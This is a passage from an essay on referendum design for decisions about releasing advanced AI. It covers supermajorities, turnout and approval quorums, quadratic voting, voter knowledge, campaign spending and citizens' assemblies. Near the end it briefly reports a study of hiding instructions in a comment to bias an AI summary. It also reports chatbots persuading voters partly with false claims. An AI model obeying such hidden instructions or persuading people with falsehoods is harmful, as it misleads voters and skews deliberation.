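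A drawback of requiring a supermajority is that the smaller group can decide for the larger one. A patient might die waiting for a treatment that 59% of voters wanted to allow. The minority can also demand something in return for its agreement, perhaps subsidies that have nothing to do with safety.

The effect of a supermajority rule also depends on which option it protects. Some constitutions require a supermajority for any amendment. If such a country had no law against deployment, a ban proposed as an amendment would need a supermajority, and developers could go ahead if it fell short. To protect people from an irreversible release, the law would have to forbid release until a supermajority of voters had approved it.

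A supermajority rule is also only as secure as the procedure for changing it. Palau's constitution required three quarters of voters to approve any exception to its nuclear prohibitions. The United States wanted a treaty that would let its nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships enter, and Palauans voted on it seven times between 1983 and 1990. A majority supported it each time, but never three quarters. In 1992 they amended the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the treaty, and in 1993 about 68% did. The original threshold delayed approval for a decade but did not prevent it. By then the Cold War had ended, so the delay may have reduced the danger that the threshold was meant to address.

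Requiring a supermajority seems justified for a release that nobody could reverse, but is much harder to justify for a limited trial that voters could end.

### How a turnout rule can reward staying at home

Many countries instead require a minimum turnout. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) describes three reasons for such quorums: a result may lack legitimacy if few people voted, an active minority may defeat a position that most citizens hold, and some changes seem too important to make without broad support.

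Suppose the release of an AI system needs a majority of votes and a turnout of at least 50%. Of 100 eligible voters, 40 vote yes and 15 vote no, so turnout is 55% and the release passes. If six of the opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 49% and the vote is void. Opponents can therefore block the release by abstaining. The rule fails May's fourth condition, because a person who switches from abstaining to voting no can cause the release to pass.

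This happened on a large scale in Italy in April 1999, when about 91.5% of valid votes favoured a change to the electoral law. Turnout was 49.6%, roughly 207,000 voters short of the required majority of the electorate. The change would have passed if that many more people had voted, even if all of them had voted no.

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites similar evidence from Oregon, where local property tax measures needed 50% turnout to pass from 1997. This rule caused 141 of 1,117 measures to fail. About half of those would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to reach 50% turnout, even if they had all voted no.

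Herrera and Mattozzi also modelled how campaigns respond to a quorum. In their model, a reform party and a status quo party spend money to get their own supporters to vote, and neither knows exactly how many supporters it has. In their numerical example without a quorum, the parties spend equal amounts, expected turnout is 50%, and each party has an even chance of winning.

With a quorum of 40%, the status quo party does best by spending nothing and hoping that turnout falls short. The reform party spends more, but expected turnout drops to 35%, when it would have exceeded 40% without the quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the "quorum paradox". In the example, a legislature that wanted a turnout of 40% would have to set the quorum at only 12% to avoid the paradox.

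A quorum can also hurt the status quo. In the same example with a quorum of 25%, the status quo party still stops campaigning, but the reformers have a 59% chance of winning. Opponents of an AI release who boycotted a vote with a low quorum might therefore help the other side win. The figures depend on the assumptions, including that nobody votes unless a party persuades them to. At a quorum of about 49% or more, both parties stop campaigning and turnout is zero, which would not happen in a real country.

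The fall in turnout, however, does appear in real votes. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) studied all the referendums held from 1970 to 2007 in countries that were in the European Union at the time of the study, and found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries that use quorums may differ in other ways, so part of that gap could have another cause, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

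A boycott can also reveal how people vote. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães warn in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (2010) that quorum rules can compromise the secrecy of the ballot. If nearly all opponents stay at home, neighbours and employers can assume that anyone who enters a polling station supports the proposal. An employee of an AI company might have good reason to avoid being seen as a supporter.

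### Counting supporters or opponents instead

An approval quorum requires a minimum number of yes votes, so opponents have no reason to stay at home. In the example with 100 electors, an approval quorum of 30% would let the 40 yes votes win whether 15 or nine opponents voted.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues compared the rules in a laboratory, using electorates of nine people. They assigned each participant a preference for change or the status quo and a cost of voting, and paid those whose side won. On average, one participant in four had a reason to vote even if their vote would not affect the result, to represent people who vote out of duty. The turnout quorum still led supporters of the status quo to abstain, but the approval quorum had almost no such effect. An earlier experiment by the same team, which left out duty, had found that both rules reduced turnout somewhat.

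Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also tested a rejection quorum, under which a proposal fails if enough people vote against it, even if more people vote for it. A country could, for example, forbid the release of a system if 30% of all electors voted no. Like a supermajority requirement, this gives a large minority a veto, but the minority has to turn out to use it. They recommend it when the aim is to protect minorities from change. It would suit an irreversible AI release better than a turnout quorum, although experiments with nine-person electorates provide little evidence of how campaigns would adapt to it.

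An approval quorum can be much stricter than it looks because the share of the vote it requires depends on turnout. In November 2022, 5.65 million Taiwanese voted to lower the voting age to 18 and 5.02 million voted against. The constitution required yes votes from half of all eligible voters, or nearly 9.62 million people. Turnout was about 59% (Taipei Times, 2022), so the amendment needed about 90% of the valid votes to pass.

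### Italy, Bulgaria, Taiwan and Paris

Real votes on technologies show how much these rules can matter. In the table, "share of all electors" means the larger side's votes divided by the number of people entitled to vote.

| Vote | Turnout | Larger side's share of the vote | Share of all electors | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy 2005, embryo research | 25.9% | 88% yes | Under 23% | Turnout above 50% | Void |
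| Bulgaria 2013, new nuclear plant | 20.2% | 61% yes | 12% | Turnout of about 60% to be binding | Parliament decided |
| Taiwan 2025, Maanshan nuclear plant | 29.5% | 74% yes | 22% | Yes votes from 25% of electors | Failed |
| Taiwan 2026, nuclear phase-out policy | 62.8% | 62% yes | 37% | Yes votes from 25% of electors | Passed |
| Paris 2023, rental e-scooters | 7.5% | 89% against | 6.6% | None | Ban |

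Italy's parliament restricted fertility treatment and embryo research in February 2004. Campaigners collected enough signatures to force votes on repealing four parts of the law. The Catholic bishops called for a boycott, and priests told their congregations that "Life cannot be put to a vote", according to Reuters' *Referendum on abolishing strict laws on assisted pregnancy looks set to fail* (2005). Between 78% and 89% of voters supported the four repeals in June 2005, but the law survived because turnout was too low. openDemocracy's *Who rules Italy?* reports a turnout of 29.8% in the north and 15.9% in the south.

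Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the president of the bishops' conference, said he was impressed by "the maturity of the Italian people", as AgenSIR's *Life has won* reported. But nobody can tell how many of the people who stayed at home agreed with the bishops and how many were not interested, and a boycott lets opponents claim both groups. If 40% of electors never vote in referendums, opponents can defeat a proposal under a 50% turnout rule by keeping just over another 10% of electors at home.

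Bulgaria's referendum in January 2013 asked whether to build a new nuclear power plant. The question named no site but was widely understood to be about Belene, a project on the Danube that the government had abandoned. Turnout was far too low to make the result binding, but a turnout above 20% sent the question to parliament. Turnout exceeded that threshold by about 15,300 voters, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s nuclear referendum question heads for Parliament after voter turnout exceeds threshold* (2013). More than half a million people voted no, and if a small fraction of them had stayed at home, the question would not have reached parliament.

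A month later, parliament voted 114 to 40 to uphold the cancellation of Belene (The Sofia Globe, *Bulgarian MPs shut down Belene proposal in Parliament*, 2013). The same motion called for new reactors at Kozloduy, Bulgaria's existing nuclear site. Because the ballot had not mentioned Belene, legislators could reject the plant that most campaigners wanted without clearly contradicting the voters.

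On 23 August 2025, Taiwan voted on whether to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant, which had closed in May, if regulators found it safe. Supporters won by 4.34 million votes to 1.51 million but fell about 664,000 short of the required number of yes votes, according to figures in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. At that turnout, they would have needed more than 85% of the valid votes. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's vote to switch on nuclear power falls short* reports that the magistrate of the plant's county took the high abstention as a rejection of nuclear energy. The chairman of a party that supported the restart took the 74% yes vote as a sign of growing acceptance, and pointed out that the county's residents had also voted yes.

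A second vote 15 months later helps to test those interpretations. On 28 November 2026, Taiwan voted to abandon its policy of phasing out nuclear power, by 7.43 million votes to 4.56 million, according to preliminary figures in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The yes vote was about 70% larger than in 2025, while the no vote had tripled. The question was different, but it seems likely that the people who voted in 2025 were unusually favourable to nuclear power, and that a majority of the wider electorate nevertheless supported it. The chairman's reading was therefore closer to the truth than the magistrate's.

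The date of the second vote probably mattered more than any change of opinion. A 2025 change in the law had again allowed referendums to be held alongside national or local elections, as Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) explains, and turnout more than doubled. *Why Is Participation Low in Referendums?* notes that turnout is generally far lower in referendums than in elections for candidates, so a quorum is much easier to reach if both happen on the same day.

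However, high turnout does not mean that people have thought about the question. In *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (Wu, 2026), the political scientist Wei-hao Huang said he had barely seen the issue during the campaign. He thought the opposition party behind the referendum wanted to use it to bring its supporters out for the local elections.

Paris set no minimum turnout when it asked residents in April 2023 whether to keep rental e-scooters. The official results (Charpenel, 2023, *Proclamation des résultats*) show that 103,084 of 1,382,322 registered voters took part, and 91,385 of them voted against the scooters. The vote was advisory, but the city had said it would follow the result, and the ban took effect on 1 September. France's transport minister called the vote "a massive democratic flop", according to Travel Tomorrow, and a member of parliament complained about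 the small number of polling stations and the lack of online or proxy voting.

Those complaints are fair, since having only 203 polling stations probably put off people who cared only slightly. But the scooters would have survived with 80,130 more votes, equal to about 6% of the people who stayed at home. With a 50% turnout quorum, the scooter companies could have won without persuading anyone. Making it easier to vote would have been a better remedy than such a quorum. A low-turnout majority is probably good enough for a reversible decision about scooters. A release of superintelligence approved by 6.6% of the electorate would be very hard to defend, and an approval quorum would prevent that without encouraging a boycott.

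### When a minority cares more

Turnout roughly indicates how much people care, because those with little interest tend to stay at home. But a simple majority vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. If 80 people want driverless lorries because deliveries would be slightly cheaper, they outvote 20 drivers who would lose their jobs. Weighting votes by stake would correct this, but officials would have to set the weights. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed with the mathematician Steven Lalley, lets voters decide for themselves how much weight to put on each question.

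Each voter receives a fixed number of credits to divide among several questions. Casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a system like this to rank more than 100 bills competing for money.

Suppose each of the 100 voters has 100 credits for a ballot with several questions about AI, including one on driverless lorries. The 80 supporters spend 1 credit each on that question, giving 80 votes in favour. The 20 drivers spend 25 credits each, which gives them five votes each, or 100 votes against. The proposal fails by 100 to 80, even though four fifths of the voters support it. If the drivers had cared less and spent 16 credits each, the vote would have tied.

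The rising price discourages voters from spending all their credits on one question. A driver's first vote costs 1 credit, but the fifth costs 9, because four votes cost 16 credits and five cost 25. Those 9 credits could buy three votes on another question. Someone who cares five times as much about one question as another should therefore cast roughly five times as many votes on it, as long as an extra vote is equally likely to change either result. If every vote cost one credit, people would tend to spend all their credits on the question they cared about most.

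Quadratic voting is much less useful for a single referendum, because voters have nothing else to spend their credits on. If the only question were whether to release a superintelligence, everyone who cared at all would cast the maximum ten votes, and the result would be the same as under simple majority. Using money instead of credits would give people a reason to cast fewer votes, but a rich investor could then buy more influence than an unemployed driver who cared much more.

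Organised groups can also exploit the way credits convert into votes. One person needs 25 credits to cast five votes, but five people can cast the same number for one credit each. Members who have different priorities could therefore agree to spread their votes across one another's causes, and all of them would gain influence. Although an official electoral roll would stop people from inventing extra voters, it would not prevent these deals.

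A voter's strength of feeling may also be a poor measure of what they have at stake. An advertising campaign could frighten people about a harmless system, and a worker might not realise that a system threatens their job. Superintelligence might put everyone's life at stake, so the number of votes each person cast under quadratic voting would mainly reflect how certain they were about the danger or the benefits. Quadratic voting seems suitable for setting priorities among many limited AI policies, but it would add little to a decision about a risk that everyone shares.

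### Double majorities in federal countries

In a federal country, a double majority can protect regional minorities. In Switzerland, constitutional amendments need a majority of both voters and cantons. Six of the 26 cantons count as half, so an amendment needs at least 12 of 23 cantonal votes. In March 2013, about 54% of voters approved an amendment on family policy, but it failed because it won only 10 cantonal votes.

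The rule gives people in small cantons far more influence than people in large ones. Uri, with fewer than 40,000 residents, has the same single vote as Zurich, with more than 1.5 million. Cantons with less than a fifth of the country's population could together block an amendment. The rule therefore treats voters unequally as well as the options. It dates from the founding of the federal state in 1848. The small Catholic cantons that had lost a civil war the year before needed a reason to trust the new constitution.

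Under the Swiss rules, a constitutional ban on advanced AI would be harder to pass than a law licensing it would be to defeat. A ban proposed by citizens' initiative would need a majority of both voters and cantons. If parliament passed a licensing law, opponents could force a referendum with 50,000 signatures and defeat the law with a simple majority of voters. But defeating it might not stop deployment, because companies might not need a licence without the law. In that case, developers could release advanced AI without winning a vote, while opponents would still need the double majority to ban it by initiative.

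Australia has used a double majority to decide who should regulate a new technology. In March 1937, the government asked voters to give the federal parliament power over aviation. About 54% agreed, but the proposal failed because only two of the six states voted in favour and the constitution required four. Aircraft still crossed state borders, so the states later passed laws to apply common rules. A country that split authority over AI in this way might also need its states to agree on common rules, which would be difficult if one state hoped to attract developers with weaker ones.

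Double majorities are useful to minorities who live in the same place, such as French speakers in Switzerland. They would help a region whose economy depended on an industry that AI was about to replace, or one that would have to supply land and electricity for AI. They would do little for translators or office clerks, who are spread across every region and could be outvoted in all of them.

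## Voters' knowledge, campaigns and citizens' assemblies

Voters may be poorly informed whatever counting rule is used. David Estlund argues that a vote has authority only if the electorate is fairly likely to judge well. Many people doubt that the public could do so on a subject as technical as AI. The most optimistic reply is based on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

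### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter has the same chance of choosing the right one, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

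This happens because individual errors tend to cancel out. On average about 5,101 of the voters would be right, which is 100 more than a majority requires. Chance typically moves the total by about 50 votes in either direction, so the majority is wrong only when the total falls about twice that far below its average, which happens about 2% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

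Real voters are not independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another's votes, but, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, voters who read the same news and learn from the same witnesses still tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose all voters rely on one safety report that has an 80% chance of being sound. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right if the report is sound and a 40% chance if it is misleading, which makes 56% overall. If 10,001 independent voters each had a 56% chance of being right, the majority would almost never be wrong. But because these voters share a source, the majority is right when the report is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding ten million voters would not improve that.

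Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared sources. They assume that the evidence helps voters at least as often as it misleads them, and conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". In the example, the crowd is right 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a single voter. Education and discussion can improve a large crowd's accuracy in their version, but not in Condorcet's, where a large enough crowd is right anyway. For a vote on AI, their version implies that the quality of the main safety evidence would matter far more than turnout.

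The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Whether a system would escape its operators' control has such an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth accepting for a cure for cancer may not. Some philosophers think moral questions also have correct answers. If so, the theorem could apply to them, but only if voters were all answering the same question. On a ballot about releasing a powerful system, one person might vote on what is best for the country and another on what is best for their own job. The result would then show which side had more supporters, but it would be poor evidence that the system was safe.

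Voters would also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. If they banned a harmless system, they might never discover that it was harmless.

### Endorsements as a substitute for knowledge

Few voters study a ballot measure closely, but they may not need to. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures to reform insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that some knew little about the measures' contents but knew which ones the insurance industry supported. They voted much like people who understood the measures fairly well. Voters who knew neither the contents nor the industry's position voted differently.

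The insurance industry's position was a useful cue because its interests were obvious. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could assume that a measure sponsored by insurers was unlikely to provide it. Insurers spent tens of millions of dollars, but their main proposal lost by about three to one. The only measure to pass had the support of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, a dissertation that combined laboratory experiments with a survey of Californians who voted on the insurance measures, similarly found that results matched what most voters wanted.

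Voting like an informed person helps only if informed people vote well. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008. Proposition 7, a measure on the ballot, would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The researchers asked voters whether they wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, how they had voted, and what they knew about the measure.

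As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like people who knew the facts. But neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line with its stated views on energy, which most people in every group did. Far more supporters of renewable energy voted no than opponents voted yes. Burnett and colleagues interpret this as a "defensive no", a vote against a measure because it is too complicated to judge.

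The study acknowledges another possible explanation: the measure was badly written, and some supporters of renewable energy understood this. Several large environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed it, so an environmentalist who voted no may have been following a good cue. The study therefore gives more support to the view that ignorance does less damage than people fear than to the view that voters panic when confused. It also covered only one measure in one city.

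Cues work only if voters have reason to trust them. Burnett and colleagues describe three ways institutions can help: penalties for lying, independent checks, and disclosure of each group's spending. In a vote on AI, a law could punish a developer for false statements about its safety tests and require it to report its campaign spending. Voters who could not understand a technical evaluation could then at least see who had paid for the advertisement about it.

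### The fluoridation votes

Endorsements were much less effective in American votes on fluoride. In 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its drinking water to reduce tooth decay, and by the early 1950s the US Public Health Service and the main dental and medical associations supported the practice. Over the next two decades, American towns held roughly a thousand referendums on it and rejected it in about three out of five.

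Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal compared hundreds of cities in *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969) and found that cities adopted fluoridation much more often where a mayor or council decided than where voters did. Some of that difference must have predated the ballots, since councils were more likely to call a referendum if fluoride was already controversial. But in opinion polls, more Americans generally favoured fluoridation than opposed it, so local campaigns probably did turn people against it.

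In *Science, Voters, and the Fluoridation Controversy* (1968), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky suggested how opponents of fluoridation could win a vote without winning the scientific argument. They needed only a few doctors or dentists to say that fluoride was dangerous. Most voters could not tell which of two medically qualified people was right, so the safest choice was to vote against fluoridation.

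The professional associations were right that fluoride prevents tooth decay, but the voters had some reason for caution. Fluoridation treats everyone in a town whether they want it or not, and a person could accept the dental evidence and still object to that. In 2024, the US National Toxicology Program linked fluoride concentrations about twice the level now recommended for American water to lower IQ in children, but found too little evidence to say whether the recommended level has any such effect.

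A vote on AI would be even harder than one on fluoride for people who rely on experts. A small number of dissenters created the doubt about fluoride, whereas the disagreement among AI researchers is real and includes the most eminent, so voters would first have to choose which experts to follow. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, while LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S."

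### California's 2012 vote on food labels

A well-funded campaign can use such doubts to overturn a large lead. Proposition 37, on California's ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on genetically modified food. In September, a poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. Opponents then spent heavily on television advertising. They raised about $46 million, including roughly $8 million from the seed company Monsanto, while supporters raised about $9 million. By late October the same poll found 44% in favour and 42% against, and the measure lost with 48.6% of the vote.

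The advertisements made the disputed claim that labels would raise grocery bills. They also mocked real exemptions, under which pet food containing meat would need a label but a steak would not. Some people who changed their minds may therefore have been better informed in November than in September, when many had probably answered yes because labels sounded harmless.

Early leads also tend to shrink when nobody spends much, as voters move from liking an idea to judging a particular law, so polls alone cannot show how much of the fall the advertising caused. But a similar measure in Oregon in 2014, which also faced a much richer opposition, lost by only 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. An advertising effect much smaller than the apparent one in California would have been enough to decide the Oregon vote.

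Polls have found two-thirds support for banning superintelligence, which is about the level of Proposition 37's early support. These polls measure opinion before any opposing campaign has begun, so they are not reliable forecasts of a referendum.

### Whether money works better for "no"

Researchers long thought that campaign spending was much more effective at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. Daniel Lowenstein, a law professor who had run California's campaign finance agency, reached that conclusion in 1982 after studying campaigns in which one side heavily outspent the other. Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups could often block a measure but could rarely get a new law passed.

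More recent studies cast doubt on the size of that difference. Supporters tend to spend most when their measure is in trouble, so large yes campaigns often end in defeat even if their advertisements win votes. In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser corrected for this statistically in California initiatives between 1976 and 2004, and found that spending by both sides had strong effects. Thomas Stratmann's 2006 study of television advertising in California also found that supporters' advertisements were effective.

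Companies have since won with a very large yes campaign. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent roughly $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them treat their drivers as contractors instead of employees. Their opponents, mainly trade unions, spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote. The leading AI companies could afford a campaign of that size many times over.

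Money therefore seems to help both sides, but a no campaign still has the easier job because it only needs to create doubt. In a referendum on banning superintelligence, developers could win by making the ban look confusing. If release were instead illegal until voters approved it, the same confusion would keep it illegal, which is another reason to prefer prohibition as the default for an irreversible step.

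### What developers know and whom they fund

Californian voters could easily interpret insurers' positions because insurers were mostly on the same side, but the AI industry is divided. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who oppose strict state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Voters would learn almost nothing from hearing only that "an AI company" supported a measure. A company might support a strict rule because it feared a disaster or because the rule would burden smaller competitors.

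Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more useful to voters. According to Landemore and Audrey Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Because these employees have inside knowledge and most would lose money if their employers fell behind, their opinion is a better cue than an advertisement, though it is not proof.

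Developers also control most of the evidence. Before a vote on a nuclear power station, independent engineers can study similar plants that have run for decades, but the developer of a new AI system knows how it was trained, runs many of the tests and decides which results outsiders see. The safety report in the earlier example would often come from the company that wanted permission. Even an honest company might report its tests selectively, so a referendum would need a rule giving independent evaluators access to the system and the right to publish their findings before the vote.

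Developers and the public also have different expectations of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's surveys of its own staff and of US adults. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future capabilities. Voters deciding on a system that does not yet exist have to rely on such forecasts.

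If the staff are right, most Americans would be voting with a much weaker technology in mind than the one they were about to get. By Condorcet's theorem, a large electorate whose members are each right 39% of the time would then almost certainly be wrong. But working at an AI company does not guarantee good judgement about AI. Employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect little from the technology are less likely to apply for a job there. The survey also doesn't show what either group would want if it accepted the other's forecast. Someone who came to believe that AI would soon make Nobel-level discoveries might become more eager for its release or more afraid of it.

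### Campaigns written by AI

AI could also change how any referendum campaign is run. David Altman, a political scientist in Chile who studies direct democracy, describes three stages at which it lowers campaigners' costs in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (January 2026). Campaigners once needed lawyers to draft an initiative that would survive in court, but a language model can now produce a draft in seconds. Software can identify the people most likely to sign a petition and direct volunteers to their streets. During the campaign, a model can write a different message for each voter, so that a pensioner and a young environmentalist receive unrelated reasons to support the same proposal.

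Altman worries most that voters would no longer share a debate. Opponents cannot answer an argument they never see, and thousands of fake online supporters could make a minority view appear popular. He also thinks short AI summaries may lead people to wrongly believe they understand a law. The losing side could reasonably wonder whether it had lost to its fellow citizens or to a machine, which would make the result harder to accept.

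He illustrates the danger with an imaginary referendum in 2029, some features of which are more plausible than others. Personal targeting may add less than he expects. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages written by the language model GPT-4 on more than 8,000 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader made them no more so. Conversation seems more powerful. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue with people about elections in three countries and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbots changed opinions more than television advertisements usually do, and the effects were especially large for the ballot measure. They persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

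Those results suggest that referendums are more exposed to persuasion than elections, because voters have weaker opinions about an unfamiliar policy than about a well-known politician. In a vote on AI, one side might also own the chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people might ask a company's product how to vote on regulating that company. Even if the company gave the product no instructions on the subject, outsiders could not easily confirm this.

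US political campaigns rapidly adopted AI-generated advertising for the November 2026 elections. Nieman Lab reported that they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, up from about $60,000 in 2024 (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, November 2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the advertisements. In October, Fortune reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a speech that the candidate never gave. These figures do not measure how many votes the advertisements changed.

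Altman proposes compulsory labels on AI-generated political material, heavy penalties for running networks of fake supporters, independent audits, and publicly funded fact-checking tools for journalists and civic groups. He admits that labels are easy to remove. His most practical proposal for a vote on AI is a compulsory period of organised public debate between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. This would give opponents time to find and answer false claims, but it would give the richer side longer to advertise.

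### Assemblies before a vote in Ireland and Oregon

A more ambitious remedy is to have a small group of ordinary people study the question first. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot, usually adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. They can spend far longer on the question than most voters would. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends in 2026 to consider how their county government should use AI. They spent about 25 hours each and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

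The best-known national example is Ireland's assembly on abortion. From November 2016, 99 citizens and a chairwoman, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, met for five weekends. In April 2017, 64% of the members voting on the question supported making abortion available without restriction as to reasons, which went further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

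The assembly probably did not persuade many voters, even though the two results, 64% and 66%, were similar. The two groups answered different questions, and in an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had made up their minds long before the campaign. The assembly's influence on politicians seems more important. It showed them that a varied group of citizens would accept a liberal law after hearing both sides, which made it safer to propose one.

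Voters may still reject a proposal that began in a citizens' assembly. Another Irish assembly recommended changes to what the constitution says about families and care. The government put its own, weaker wording to voters in March 2024, and 68% voted against the family amendment and 74% against the care amendment.

Oregon has tested whether a small group of voters can inform the rest of the electorate. Under its Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning the campaigns and independent experts about a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

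In 2010, a panel considered a measure to impose long minimum sentences on repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. Most members were sympathetic at first, but they ended up opposing it by 21 to 3, partly because it could have imposed 25-year sentences for less serious offences than voters had in mind. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues ran an online experiment with Oregon voters who had not yet read the pamphlet. About two thirds of those who did not see the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who read the statement. Those who read it also knew more about what the measure would do.

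The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, because many people never read the statement. A statement can have a large effect on its readers without changing the result. For a vote on AI, reaching voters might matter as much as running a good panel. A government could print the statement on the ballot paper, but this would give great power to whoever organised the panel and chose its experts.

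On some questions, more study doesn't produce agreement. Oregon's panel on the 2014 food labelling measure split 11 to 9 against it, almost as evenly as the voters did. Voters could still learn from the panel's statement which claims were false, but they got no clear cue from it about how to vote.

### What an assembly on AI could decide

Supporters of assemblies usually want them to focus on values. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* suggests that experts should determine what is possible, and that public deliberation should be used to decide what is desirable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone, and later review whether they respected accepted norms.

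This division of work fits the jury theorem's requirement that factual questions have correct answers, but the work can't be divided cleanly. People cannot say whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size, and experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI. An assembly would have to decide what to do under that disagreement. It could, for example, recommend delaying release until the most pessimistic of several independent evaluators puts the risk below a stated level. Ordinary people can make that judgement about caution, and it would give officials a rule to apply.

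The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI tools could also make assemblies much larger, by summarising discussions among tens of thousands of people who still talk in small groups. This would give some of the power to whoever designs the tools. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) points out that participants in a large online discussion cannot read every proposal, so an algorithm has to choose which ones each person sees and how to present the group's opinion. A system that always showed the most popular proposals first might hide a good one that arrived late. Grossi finds that researchers have barely studied which algorithms would treat participants fairly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines how a participant could hide instructions in a comment to make an AI summary favour one side.

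### Landemore and Tang's proposal for a global assembly

The most ambitious proposal comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said AI development should slow down, Landemore and Tang proposed that its pace be set by a citizens' assembly representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) presents assemblies as part of a worldwide tradition that includes Swiss open-air parliaments and Indian village councils.

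Landemore and Tang's argument relies on what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each could catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and settle for a hare only when they stop trusting the others. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies, and the governments of the United States and China, are in this position. Each would prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race, but fears that the others will not keep to it.

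Suppose two developers would each gain 4 if both slowed down. A developer that raced would gain 3 whatever its rival did, and one that slowed down alone would gain nothing. A developer would then do better to slow down if it thought its rival was more than 75% likely to do the same. Reliable information about the rival could be enough to end the race without a world government. Landemore and Tang say that this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe, a role they give the assembly.

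The argument fails if winning the race is worth more than a shared slowdown. If a developer could get a payoff of 5 by racing while its rival held back, it would do better to race whatever the rival did, and only penalties would stop it. Landemore and Tang consider a temporary lead worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is true for a developer that takes the danger seriously. A government that thinks the risk is small and the military advantage large would value the lead more, and a report from randomly chosen citizens would not change its incentives.

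Washington and Beijing also might not trust the assembly as a witness. Its members could not inspect a model themselves and would depend on technical evaluators, so any doubts about the evaluators would remain. Members from authoritarian countries might face pressure at home. The assembly seems better suited to saying what pace people would accept than to certifying that companies are keeping to it.

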